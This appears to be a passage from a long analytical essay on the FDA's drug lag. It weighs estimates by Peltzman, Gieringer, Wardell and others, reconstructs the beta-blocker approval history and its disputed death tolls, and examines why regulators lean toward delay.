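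The FDA's defenders disputed how many deaths the delay had caused. "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today," an agency lawyer told David Seidman, who quoted the remark in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* and agreed with it. If officials do weigh a drug's benefits, they probably approve life-saving drugs fastest, so an estimate based on the average delay for all drugs would overstate the deaths.

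Schmidt's successor, Donald Kennedy, answered the critics in 1978 with "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He defended the slowest decisions, those on beta-blockers, as protection against a possible cancer risk. Wardell replied in the same journal that the benefits far outweighed that risk. He also disputed that the FDA could recognise important drugs early. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, had been on sale abroad for several years when its maker applied in December 1974 to test it in the United States. The FDA put it in a class that did not merit fast review, and its advisory committee on neurological drugs did not see it until October 1977. The 1989 comparison also supports Wardell on this point, since important drugs came late to the United States as well as minor ones.

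### Peltzman and the drugs that never appeared

Comparing launch dates misses drug loss. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to include it by estimating how many drugs would have appeared if Congress had not passed the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that no one had marketed before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

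To find out how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman built a model of new drug introductions from 1948 to 1962. He assumed that companies wanted more drugs on the market when prescription sales and spending on doctors were rising, and fewer when many drugs already existed. The model fitted the yearly changes in that period well. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

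He then estimated the value of the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and sales would have dropped within a few years. But the average new drug of 1960–62 held 8.3 per cent of its market both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste and had cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

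One of the two main objections from Peltzman's critics was that the fall in new drugs had begun before the amendments took effect and had also happened in other countries. Gieringer agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but thought this objection was serious, and cited Kennedy's article in support of it. He added that drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide.

Peltzman had already addressed the early decline. New drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and his model attributed nearly all of that fall to market conditions. It also predicted a recovery, which did not happen. To address the decline abroad, he used Wardell's figures. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide slump would have left that ratio about the same. Peltzman also argued that the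 American law had reduced the number of British drugs, because British firms depended on American sales. The fall in the ratio is good evidence that something specific to the United States held back new drugs after 1962, but it can't separate the effect of the law from that of the alarm over thalidomide. Gieringer cites a later estimate by Steven Wiggins, based only on data from the 1970s, that regulation cut the rate of new drugs by 60 per cent.

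The other objection is to using sales as a measure of health. Gieringer noted that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often sold extremely well. Patients often get better without treatment, and a doctor may credit a useless pill for the recovery. Peltzman checked his result against expert judgments, including the American Medical Association's reviews of individual drugs. By a deliberately harsh standard, 16 of the 80 reviewed drugs from 1960–62 were either ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. This is the best evidence in his paper that the law improved the quality of new drugs. Peltzman answered that the money wasted on the poor drugs was small compared with the value of the good ones, and that the 16 had lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year.

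The 1973 paper set drug safety aside and measured losses in dollars rather than deaths, so a missing drug for hay fever could count for as much as one for heart failure. Popular summaries tend to obscure what the paper measured. The website Econlib, drawing on Peltzman's longer 1974 study, describes a fall in "effective" new drugs from 43 a year to 16, although the 1973 count included every new chemical entity, whether it worked or not. Truth on the Market (2023) reports that Peltzman later called the proof-of-efficacy rule "a public health disaster" but conceded that the historical harm is hard to assess.

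Later writers infer drug loss from the rising cost of development. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* puts the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug at $179 million in the 1970s and $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. An increase that large must have made some drugs not worth developing. But Congress added the efficacy requirement in a single change in 1962, so a cost that kept rising for fifty years probably has other causes as well.

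### Gieringer's two columns

Gieringer wanted an estimate in lives, with the deaths from delay on one side and the casualties that caution had prevented on the other.

To estimate the deaths, he took eleven causes of death for which drugs had improved treatment, from high blood pressure to polio, and looked at how far their death rates fell between 1950 and 1977. He then estimated how much of each fall was due to drugs, based on his reading of the statistics and conversations with medical experts. He called the results "best guess" estimates. Altogether, he credited drugs with 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people.

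Spread over 27 years, the lower figure is a gain of a little under 2 per 100,000 each year. In a population of about 200 million, each year of progress therefore saves about 3,700 more lives. A country that is always one year behind loses that many lives each year, or 37,000 in a decade. The upper figure gives 76,000 per decade. Gieringer scaled these totals to the 8 to 19 months that the FDA then spent on important drugs, excluded tuberculosis from the low estimate, and estimated a loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade.

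For the other column, he listed drug accidents worldwide from 1950 to 1980 with at least 100 serious casualties. Three of them accounted for most of the victims:

- Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects.
- Overly strong asthma inhalers killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere.
- The diarrhoea drug clioquinol crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan.

All three drug disasters happened mainly in countries with looser rules. Gieringer estimated that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Of the three drugs, the FDA had blocked only thalidomide, and Gieringer thought it might have done so by accident. In 13 of 22 later animal experiments, researchers failed to detect thalidomide's effect on the fetus.

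The two columns don't measure the same thing, however. Gieringer counted the benefit of being stricter than other rich countries, but he counted the cost of the FDA's entire review, including months that foreign regulators also took. A fair comparison would count only the extra months. He also left out the benefit of harmful drugs that companies never submitted because they expected the FDA to refuse them. But he understated the cost too, by leaving out all drug loss and the nonfatal strokes and other illnesses that earlier drugs would have prevented.

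About three quarters of the lives Gieringer counts as lost to delay come from high blood pressure and stroke, which mostly kill older people, while many of the casualties he counts as prevented by caution are newborns. If each death from delay took 10 years of life, and each casualty was a newborn who lost 70, which overstates the harm of most injuries, his totals would become 210,000 to 1.2 million life-years lost to delay per decade, against 350,000 to 700,000 saved by caution. Delay might still cause the greater loss, but the two ranges overlap.

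Another problem with citing his range as a record of what the FDA did is that most of the falls in mortality came from drugs approved before 1962, when, as Gieringer points out, FDA delays were fairly short. He was estimating how many deaths a delay would cause if new drugs kept saving lives at the old rate. He used beta-blockers as a clear case of a class of drugs that the agency had held up after 1962.

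### From thousands to billions

Recent totals are far larger than any of these. One estimate is that delayed drugs caused about 102 million deaths worldwide between 1962 and 2024, with a range of 37 million to 214 million. Free the People's *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans* reports Mary Ruwart's calculation of roughly 150 million deaths through 2009. That can't be a count of Americans, since only about two million Americans died each year from all causes. The figure may be a misprint for 15 million, which would fit much better with the page's statement that the total is more than ten times the number of American war dead.

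| Estimate | Delay counted | Who is counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute, misoprostol | 9½-month FDA review | Americans, one drug | 8,000–15,000 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute, streptokinase | Two-year FDA review | Americans, one drug | 22,000 |
| Gieringer | FDA reviews of 8–19 months | Americans, all new drugs | 21,000–120,000 per decade |
| Think Global Health | Late access to cancer drugs | Five Latin American countries | 8,694 |
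| The 102 million estimate | 8.2 years of testing for efficacy | The world, 1962–2024 | 102 million |

The estimate of 102 million deaths attributes to the efficacy rule every death that the drugs would have prevented between the end of safety tests and approval, an average of 8.2 years. Dividing 102 million by 8.2 implies that these drugs save about 12 million people a year, equal to more than a fifth of the world's annual deaths.

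Much of the difference from Gieringer's range comes from definitions. A delay of 8.2 years is 5 to 12 times as long as the reviews he counted. The world has about twenty times the population of the United States, and 62 years is about six decades. Multiplying his range by these factors gives roughly 32 million to 77 million deaths, without any new evidence about how well drugs work. Scaling from the United States to the world also assumes that patients in poor countries would have received each drug on the day the FDA allowed it.

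*Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, by Mike Sinn, uses the same 8.2 years but counts far more deaths. Sinn takes all 150,000 people who die of disease each day, assumes that research could eventually prevent 92.6 per cent of these deaths, and multiplies by the 8.2 years saved, which gives 416 million future deaths. He then adds 204 years that he thinks a vastly larger programme of cheap trials would gain, which brings the total to 10.7 billion. He defends the 92.6 per cent by pointing to the rise in life expectancy since 1900. Most of the total depends on a forecast of how quickly science would find treatments that do not yet exist, which records of past approvals cannot test.

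Ruwart's article in Life Extension Magazine also includes the three to six years that companies spend on earlier laboratory and animal studies, some of which they did voluntarily before 1962.

Counting the full length of the trials as delay assumes that someone already knew which drugs worked, but the trials were needed to find that out. Most drugs that enter phase 2 get no further. If doctors had been free to prescribe every drug that passed its first safety tests, patients would have received the failures along with the successes, and some would have taken a failed drug instead of a treatment that worked.

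## The beta-blocker case

The number of Americans who died waiting for beta-blockers depends on when researchers knew that the drugs saved lives and on which use the critics mean. The FDA approved the three main uses (treating angina, treating high blood pressure and preventing death after a heart attack) years apart and on different evidence. Popular accounts often combine the length of the delay for one use with the number of deaths for another.

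### The approval dates

Britain approved propranolol in 1965 and the United States in 1968, according to Gieringer. At first the FDA allowed it only for a narrow set of uses, against the advice of expert cardiologists.

The accounts disagree about what happened after 1968. Marotta on Money's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, which reprints a text from a website critical of the FDA, dates the approval for high blood pressure and angina to 1978. Daniel Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, writes that beta-blockers reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. The Competitive Enterprise Institute gives the same two years and calls the interval a ten-year delay. Both describe it as a delay in a treatment for heart-attack patients, which can't be right because the FDA did not approve any beta-blocker for preventing deaths after a heart attack until November 1981. Propranolol had been on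 sale in the United States since 1968, so the 1976 date probably refers to the approval for high blood pressure.

In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, which Merck sold as Blocadren. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, propranolol was the next to be approved for preventing cardiovascular death, and metoprolol was the third. Marotta on Money calls timolol the second beta-blocker allowed in the United States, but Citeline's *CIBA-GEIGY's SECOND BETA-BLOCKER IS TRASICOR (OXPRENOLOL)* reports that metoprolol had been on the American market since 1978. American doctors could therefore prescribe at least two beta-blockers before timolol arrived, and the law let them prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA had not approved.

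### The halt over tumours

For much of the 1970s the FDA held back new beta-blockers, and new uses of propranolol, until companies had run long-term animal studies, because it suspected that several drugs in the class caused tumours. In his 1978 answer to the critics, Donald Kennedy wrote that certain beta-blockers now appeared to be potential causes of tumours. He argued that the requirement had spared Americans a dangerous exposure, since a great many patients would take these drugs for years. Wardell replied that companies and the agency had spent about seven years on "scientific wheel-spinning", re-examining questions whose answers were already well known.

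Kennedy's reasoning suits some patients better than others. A person with moderately high blood pressure may take a drug for decades and can choose among older ones, so even a small risk of cancer might outweigh the benefit. Heart-attack survivors were in much greater danger. According to Time's *Hope after heart attacks*, about 350,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack, and about 10 per cent of them died within a year. For them, a small risk of a later tumour would have been worth taking if the drug substantially lowered the risk of death, but for most of the 1970s nobody could be sure that it did.

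The halt's harm to patients with angina or high blood pressure is hard to express as deaths. The plainest benefit of a beta-blocker for angina is less chest pain, while the benefits for high blood pressure include fewer strokes. Wardell points out that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Some Americans probably had strokes that a newer drug would have prevented. But the number is uncertain, because most people with high blood pressure did not have it under control even though drugs for it were already on sale.

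The famous death tolls are based on annual figures for heart-attack survivors. The 2026 essay that opens with beta-blockers measures the delay up to their approval for high blood pressure, but its figure of thousands of deaths a year appears to come from the research on heart attacks.

### When researchers proved the benefit

In 1974 a trial of alprenolol, another beta-blocker, reported fewer sudden deaths among heart-attack survivors. Wardell dated the clinical evidence from that year.

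The first large trial tested practolol, a beta-blocker that was on sale in Britain. Doctors in several countries gave either practolol or a placebo to 3,038 patients, starting one to four weeks after a heart attack. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking the drug. The researchers planned to treat 4,000 patients for at least a year but stopped early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reported significantly fewer deaths among the patients who took the drug. *Reduction in mortality after myocardial infarction with long-term beta-adrenoceptor blockade* (1977) gave the final figures. In the placebo group 78 of 1,533 patients died, compared with 48 of 1,520 in the practolol group, a reduction of 38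 per cent.

This was good evidence, but it had limits. The trial ended early, with a difference of only 30 deaths. Nearly all of the benefit was among patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart, and a benefit concentrated in one group of patients can be due to chance. The researchers had tested only practolol, but they hypothesized that other beta-blockers would work as well and recommended that doctors use one of those instead.

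Over the next five years, smaller trials failed to confirm this finding. *Practolol in acute myocardial infarction* (Barber, Boyle and colleagues, 1976) found no overall reduction in deaths among 298 patients, although those who arrived with a fast heartbeat did better. Other researchers gave propranolol or a placebo to 720 people who had survived damage to the front of the heart, the group that practolol had seemed to help. They were looking for a 50 per cent cut in deaths and did not find one. In *Randomised trial comparing propranolol with atenolol* (Wilcox, Roland and colleagues, 1980), treatment started as soon as patients entered a coronary care unit. After a year, there was no significant difference in deaths among 388 patients given propranolol, atenolol or a placebo, but many had stopped the treatment.

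None of these trials was large enough to rule out a reduction of a quarter or a third, so they did not refute the practolol result. But an FDA official reviewing the evidence in 1980 would have had one large positive trial, of a drug too toxic for long-term use, and several inconclusive trials of other drugs.

The Norwegian timolol trial, published in April 1981, was much more convincing. It compared timolol with a placebo in 1,884 heart attack patients, who began treatment 7 to 28 days after the attack and were followed for 12 to 33 months. In the placebo group 152 patients died, compared with 98 in the timolol group. A later review, *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, puts the reduction in deaths at 39.4 per cent and in sudden deaths at 44.6 per cent. It also reports that the early benefit remained when some of the patients were followed up six years later, so timolol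 did more than postpone deaths by a few months.

The American trial, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 patients aged 30 to 69. Its 31 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled them from 1978 to 1980, according to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (1993). The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the government body that ran the trial, stopped it nine months early because the drug was working. After an average of two years, 7.2 per cent of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8 per cent of the placebo group. *JAMA* published the announcement on 6 November 1981, the same month the FDA approved timolol.

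By 1982 researchers had results from at least eleven randomised trials, and not all were favourable. *One year's treatment with propranolol after myocardial infarction* (1982) reports that propranolol cut sudden deaths among 560 high-risk patients in Norway from 23 to 11, but the fall in total deaths, from 37 to 25, was not statistically significant. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*, a recent review, describes less encouraging results for other drugs. Sotalol did not significantly reduce deaths. In one trial of oxprenolol, patients who started within four months of their heart attack lived longer, but those who started more than a year afterwards did worse than patients on a placebo. In another, with 1,741 patients, somewhat more people died on oxprenolol than on the placebo, though the difference could have been due to chance. The practolol researchers had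 been right about timolol and propranolol, but a regulator who approved every beta-blocker based on their hypothesis would have approved some that did not work.

Critics could answer that the FDA delayed the proof. Wardell argued that the agency's policy had set back heart treatment by years, because money and people that might have gone into trials on preventing deaths went into repeating old work. An American trial of propranolol might well have started before 1978 if the FDA had been more welcoming. But European researchers, including those in Britain and Norway, did not need the FDA's permission for trials at home, and they had no second large positive result until 1981 either.

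Wardell's stronger example of blocked research was aspirin. In 1969 an FDA reviewing officer stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether ordinary doses of aspirin prevented second heart attacks. The agency kept asking for more data and more animal studies, and Squibb gave up. In 1974 the government began a $16 million study of the same question. Because the FDA delayed the evidence itself, a count of deaths that starts when a drug is proven to work would leave out the harm from that delay.

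### Practolol's side effects

The usual account leaves out the harm practolol did to patients. Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain between 1969 and 1975, of which 100 were severe. The United States had about four times as many people as Britain, so, assuming similar use, the delay there might have prevented about 4,000 claims and 400 severe injuries.

It did so largely by luck. The FDA was worried about tumours, but practolol injured the eyes, skin and abdomen. Nothing in Kennedy's defence suggests that the agency had foreseen these injuries.

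Wardell knew about practolol's side effects. He offered his estimate of lives lost in reply to defenders of the FDA, who had cited practolol as an example of the harm that the drug lag prevented. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, Wardell argued that doctors could keep the toxicity small and that heart-attack patients would gladly accept it. His argument was reasonable for those patients, because practolol prevented about one death for every 50 people treated in the large trial. If severe reactions were much rarer than one in 50, the drug did them more good than harm.

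Wardell estimated the deaths due to the absence of practolol, but the researchers who ran that trial had advised doctors in September 1975 to use a different beta-blocker. Propranolol was already on sale in the United States, and doctors there could have prescribed it without waiting for practolol.

### Where the death tolls come from

Wardell wrote in 1978 that practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. In 1979 he changed this to "at least" 10,000, provided doctors used the drug optimally. The figure is on the high side. In the large trial, practolol lowered the share of patients who died by 1.9 percentage points. If all 350,000 survivors a year had benefited that much, the drug would have prevented about 6,800 deaths among them over the length of the trial. Preventing 10,000 would require longer treatment, or patients at greater risk than those in the trial.

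The official estimates of 1981 are better founded. When the government stopped the propranolol trial, William Friedewald of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute said that regular use of the drug could save at least 6,500 lives a year. The FDA estimated 6,500 to 10,000 for timolol, according to a newspaper report that Gieringer cites. The trials support numbers of this size. Propranolol lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points over two years, or about 9,100 lives for each year's heart attack survivors if all of them took it. Timolol lowered the rate by 5.8 points, or about 20,400 lives. But the Norwegian researchers who tested timolol judged only about half of the patients they assessed suitable for the trial, and half of 20,400 is close to the FDA's upper figure.

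Some later accounts give a figure well above the range that Gieringer took from the 1981 newspaper report. The economist Walter Williams (2018), in *FDA Policies Kill*, writes that the FDA boasted in 1981 that its newly approved drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. This is at best an upper limit, because reaching it would have required more than 80 per cent of all survivors to take timolol and benefit as much as the carefully selected Norwegian patients.

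Williams concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting, roughly 17,000 a year for six years. But the 100,000 figure is older than that calculation. The Wall Street Journal published an editorial headed "100,000 Killed" on 2 November 1981, more than three weeks before it reported the FDA's estimate for timolol. The figure probably comes from multiplying Wardell's 10,000 by ten years. Henninger, who wrote most of the Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, uses at least 10,000 lives a year in *Drug Lag*, along with the delay from 1967 to 1976 that the Competitive Enterprise Institute counts as ten years. If the editorial used the same numbers, it counted deaths from 1967, eight years before the first large trial reported any benefit.

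The highest of these estimates is attributed to Louis Lasagna, Wardell's co-author on the drug lag. *How many people has the FDA killed today?*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It that reproduces an older magazine article, says that he estimated 119,000 deaths and that the FDA held up beta-blockers for eight years. Lasagna, or whoever reported his estimate, very probably multiplied 17,000 deaths a year by seven years, which gives exactly 119,000. No round annual figure gives that total over eight years, and seven years passed between the first evidence in 1974 and the approval of timolol in 1981.

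Gieringer multiplied the FDA's own range by the same seven years and got 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. Multiplying Wardell's 10,000 a year by the three years between propranolol's British and American approvals gives 30,000. That total would be the least defensible, because the three years ended in 1968, before any trial had shown that the drug prevented deaths after a heart attack.

| Toll | Who gives it | Probable calculation | Main weakness |
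|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000–70,000 | Gieringer | 6,500–10,000 × 7 years | Counts from 1974, on early evidence |
| 100,000 | Wall Street Journal, 1981 | 10,000 × 10 years | Counts from before any large trial |
| Up to 100,000 | Williams | 17,000 × 6 years | Highest annual figure |
| 119,000 | Lasagna, at second hand | 17,000 × 7 years | Highest annual figure, from 1974 |

The different totals therefore do little to confirm one another. Each is one of two or three annual figures multiplied by a number of years, which depends on when the writer starts counting. The writers all assume that every suitable patient would have taken the drug from the first day.

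### How many patients would have taken the drug

Doctors adopted the treatment slowly after the FDA had approved it. According to The Hospitalist's *Beta-Blockers and Acute Myocardial Infarction*, it took nearly 20 years from the 1981 American trial for beta-blockers to become standard practice after a heart attack. AAFP's *Policy and Health Issues in the News* reports that in December 1998 the American Medical Association and five specialist societies wrote to 170,000 physicians about the evidence because too few eligible patients were getting prescriptions. Other proven heart medicines were also underused. According to the University of Florida's *Many Heart Attack Patients Nationwide Are Not Receiving The Best Medications* (1997), hospitals were discharging more than half of heart-attack patients without many of the seven drugs that the university's researchers recommended.

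As with misoprostol, a late approval still does harm when adoption is slow, as long as approval is what starts adoption. That is doubtful for beta-blockers, because propranolol was in American pharmacies throughout the 1970s, and a doctor persuaded by the practolol trial could have prescribed it to heart-attack survivors at any time. Gieringer acknowledges this but says that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The law also barred companies from promoting those uses, so approval probably did speed up adoption somewhat.

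This point is a bigger problem for Marotta on Money's text, which blames the FDA for "probably tens of thousands" of deaths from withholding beta-blockers, but also argues that doctors learn quickly about unapproved uses of drugs and prescribe them widely without waiting for the agency. If heart specialists did this in the 1970s, they could have given propranolol to heart attack survivors as soon as the evidence was good enough, and the FDA's refusal to approve that use would have caused few deaths.

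### Newer evidence about beta-blockers

Some cardiologists now doubt that beta-blockers help most heart-attack patients. Treatment has changed since 1981. Doctors now reopen blocked arteries with clot-dissolving drugs, balloons and stents, so the heart often suffers less damage and the patient has less to gain from a beta-blocker.

The observational evidence is mixed. *Short-term/long-term prognosis with or without beta-blockers in patients without heart failure* followed about 2,500 patients whose hearts still pumped normally after a heart attack. Of those who left hospital with a beta-blocker, 8.1 per cent died, against 8.3 per cent of those who left without one. *Beta-blockers provide a differential survival benefit in patients with coronary artery disease* compared matched pairs of patients who had received stents or similar treatment. Among heart attack patients, those who took beta-blockers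 had a 22 per cent lower risk of death than those who did not, but among patients with angina, those who took the drugs lived no longer. Doctors chose who got the drug in both studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Randomised trials can give a better answer. *Design and rationale of the Danish trial of beta-blocker treatment* (Kristensen, Bovin and colleagues, 2020) describes one planned for patients whose hearts pump without serious impairment.

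Even if trials of this kind find no benefit, they can't show that beta-blockers were useless to patients in 1975, who had no stents and often had badly damaged hearts. Trials from that period remain the right evidence for estimating its deaths. But the newer results matter to anyone who assumes the drugs would save 10,000 lives a year in any period. Doctors took nearly 20 years to adopt beta-blockers, so the treatment became standard only after other treatments had reduced its value. The approval delay therefore affected the low levels of use in the 1980s, when the benefit was large, more than the high levels reached later.

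### A reworked estimate

A more careful estimate keeps the official range of 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year but changes the length of the delay and the share of patients given the drugs. The delay should run from when there was proof of benefit until November 1981. The share of patients should be well below 100%. A quarter to a half is a reasonable guess for the years after approval, since many patients were still not getting beta-blockers in the 1990s.

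| Start of the delay | Length | Deaths, if every suitable patient took the drug | Deaths, if a quarter to a half did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practolol report, September 1975 | 6 years 2 months | 40,000–62,000 | 10,000–31,000 |
| Final practolol figures, August 1977 | 4 years 3 months | 28,000–43,000 | 7,000–21,000 |
| Timolol trial, April 1981 | 7 months | 3,800–5,800 | 900–2,900 |

The choice of starting date matters most. April 1981 is the most defensible choice, because a large trial then first showed a clear benefit from a beta-blocker that patients could safely take for years. The FDA needed some of the next seven months to check the data, so not all of that time was avoidable.

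The case for 1977 is that propranolol was a familiar drug and the practolol result was strong. A bolder agency could have approved propranolol for heart-attack survivors while it waited for another trial. That would have been the right decision, but the same reasoning would have led it to approve oxprenolol too. September 1975 is too early because the first report was provisional and lacked some of the data.

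On this evidence, the FDA's delay in approving beta-blockers for heart-attack survivors led to between 1,000 and 3,000 deaths if the count starts from firm proof, and could have led to as many as 20,000 if the agency should have acted on the practolol trial. Both figures would be lower if approval had little effect on what doctors prescribed. Deaths from strokes that newer blood-pressure drugs might have prevented would add to the total, but nobody has counted them. The delay also spared perhaps 400 Americans severe injury from practolol. A toll of 100,000 would require every suitable patient to have been taking a beta-blocker since 1971, four years before the first large trial reported.

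## Why a drug regulator leans toward delay

Whether the FDA's slowness with beta-blockers is relevant to AI depends on its cause. Critics blame how Congress and the press treat officials, and they expect the same treatment to slow any agency with a veto.

### The incentive theory

If a drug regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the people it injures, and reporters can interview them. If she delays a good drug, the patients it would have saved die of the disease they already had. Nobody can tell which of the dead would have lived, because the loss appears only in a comparison of death rates. She can therefore expect hearings over a harmful drug she approved but not over a good one she delayed. If she wants to avoid blame, she will ask for more evidence than patients' interests justify.

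British doctors, for example, had nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, five years before American doctors did. According to Henninger, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in that time from the riskier sedatives they took instead. Anyone investigating one of those deaths would have blamed the older sedative rather than the lack of nitrazepam.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that the harm from wrongly banning a useful drug is undetectable, while the harm from approving a dangerous one makes headlines, so the FDA will do whatever brings it the least public condemnation, regardless of the effect on health. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (American Enterprise Institute, 1976) adds that officials suffer for a bad approval, while patients and companies bear all the losses from a delay. An official would therefore have a personal reason to wait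 even if they knew exactly how many people the delay would kill.

Sam Kazman made the same case in *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, a 1987 Washington Post piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute. He wrote that 20 or so deaths from an approved drug would bring out reporters and congressional panels, and he asked when readers had last seen the grieving family of a drug-lag victim on the news. He estimated that the delay in approving TPA, a clot-dissolving drug, had already led to 3,160 deaths.

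The publication of that estimate is some evidence against the strongest form of the theory. A national newspaper printed a death toll while the FDA was still deciding, and the agency approved TPA within months. The estimate was also doubtful. Kazman assumed TPA would prevent twice as many deaths as streptokinase, but the study reported in 1990 did not find that advantage.

### Schmidt's remark and the Kennedy hearings

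Critics often support the theory with a remark by Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner. As Henninger quotes him, Schmidt said that Congress had held more hearings to criticise drug approvals than the agency could count, and that staff had learned they would probably face an investigation if they settled a controversy by approving the drug. He concluded that "congressional pressure for our negative action on new drug applications is, therefore, intense".

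Henninger dates Schmidt's remark to 1972, which must be wrong. Schmidt was commissioner from July 1973 to November 1976, according to the FDA's official biography, *Alexander M. Schmidt*. In 1972 he was a medical school dean in Illinois and was not responsible for drug approvals. The remark fits his years in office much better, especially the period after Senator Edward Kennedy's 1974 hearings on the agency.

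Schmidt described those hearings in an oral history interview with the FDA (1985). He had gone to the Senate ready to explain the approval process, but dissident employees of his own agency had come to testify against it. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader were meanwhile accusing the FDA of approving unsafe drugs to please industry. Schmidt investigated the employees' charges, but hardly anyone trusted the result because he had run the inquiry himself. By his account, a second panel then confirmed his findings. Senior staff spent weeks responding instead of approving drugs, so the hearings slowed the agency down even apart from any fear they caused.

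However, he said that the hearings were far from the most important event of his time in office. He attributed the delays in heart medicine specifically to the cardiovascular division, which he said "hadn't approved anything in year after year after year", and said that breaking it up had helped. Grabowski notes that the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs had also acknowledged that some medical officers there were too conservative.

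This is a problem for critics who use beta-blockers as their main example, because the delay is weaker evidence about regulators in general if a few reviewers in one division caused much of it. But the two explanations overlap. One of the reviewers whom managers transferred out of the division was among the dissidents at the hearing. Congress gave the most cautious staff a powerful audience, which would have made it harder for managers to overrule them. The American lag in the following decade also extended well beyond heart drugs.

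Britain is a partial test of the theory, because its regulators also decided which drugs could be sold but were less exposed to blame. Grabowski reports that they relied more on outside professionals, whose careers did not depend on the agency, and that this seems to have led to less bias toward delay. He quotes Derrick Dunlop, a writer on the British system, who said American officials faced "formidable grillings by Congressional Committees". Dunlop also thought Congress had tied the FDA to rigid rules that relied more on animal experiments.

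Those rules suggest that some of the caution came from the law and public opinion. The Delaney Amendment of 1958 banned food additives that caused cancer in animals, even if only at extreme doses. In 1986 the FDA tried to declare certain cosmetic dyes safe, one of which carried a cancer risk to humans of at most 1 in 19 billion. Henninger recounts that the advocacy group Public Citizen sued and stopped it. The FDA faced the same legal and public pressures when it halted beta-blockers over animal tumours.

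More recent evidence of a bias comes from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), which reports that when the FDA and its scientific advisers disagree, the agency is far more likely to refuse the drug than to approve it. This fits the theory, but an unbiased agency could produce the same pattern if its advisers supported most drugs. Suppose advisers support 80 drugs out of 100 and oppose 20, and the agency overrules them one time in ten in each direction. It will refuse eight drugs that the advisers supported and approve two that they opposed. The comparison is only informative alongside the number of favourable and unfavourable votes.

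### When waiting is the right decision

An agency can demand strong evidence without being biased. Suppose that a drug has a probability *p* of being beneficial, that it would save *B* lives a year if it is, and that it would kill *H* people a year if it is not. An official who counts every death equally should approve it when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than H ÷ (B + H).

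If wrongly approving a drug would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, a regulator should approve any drug that is more likely than not to help. If the disease is deadly and the drug could save ten times as many people as it could kill, a probability of about 9 per cent is enough. For a sedative that relieves morning sickness, the possible harm might be ten times the possible benefit, and she should want to be about 91 per cent sure. Because the right threshold depends on this ratio, one standard for all drugs will be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

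Fear of blame has the same effect as inflating *H*. If an official counts each death from a bad drug as ten deaths, she will demand 91 per cent certainty when 50 per cent would be right, and 50 per cent when 9 per cent would be. Critics of the FDA therefore need to show that it asked for more certainty than the ratio justified. They have no case for thalidomide, but they have a fairly good one for beta-blockers after 1977, because the possible risk of tumours mattered much less for heart-attack survivors than for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

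Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA also delays because waiting lets it learn more about a drug before committing itself. In his view the agency protects its reputation, which is part of why doctors and patients trust new drugs. It can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, but it can't easily undo an approval without damaging that reputation.

Waiting can also be best for patients. A drug might have an 80 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance of killing 1,000, and a one-year trial would show which it does. The table shows the expected results over ten years.

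| Decision | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Approve now, with no way to withdraw the drug | 6,000 |
| Wait a year, then approve only if the drug works | 7,200 |
| Approve now, and withdraw it after a year if it is harmful | 7,800 |

A year's delay saves 1,200 lives on average if nobody can withdraw the drug after approval, even though the drug would probably have worked, but early approval is better if the agency can withdraw it promptly. The example assumes that the trial continues at the same pace after approval. In practice, trials often slow down because patients have less reason to risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug.

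A regulator that can detect a mistake early has less reason to fear making one, which helps to explain why some other countries approved drugs faster. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that well-developed systems for monitoring drugs after sale tended to speed up approval abroad, because wide use reveals things about a drug that limited trials cannot. Wardell's research found that Britain also monitored drugs after sale more seriously than the United States did.

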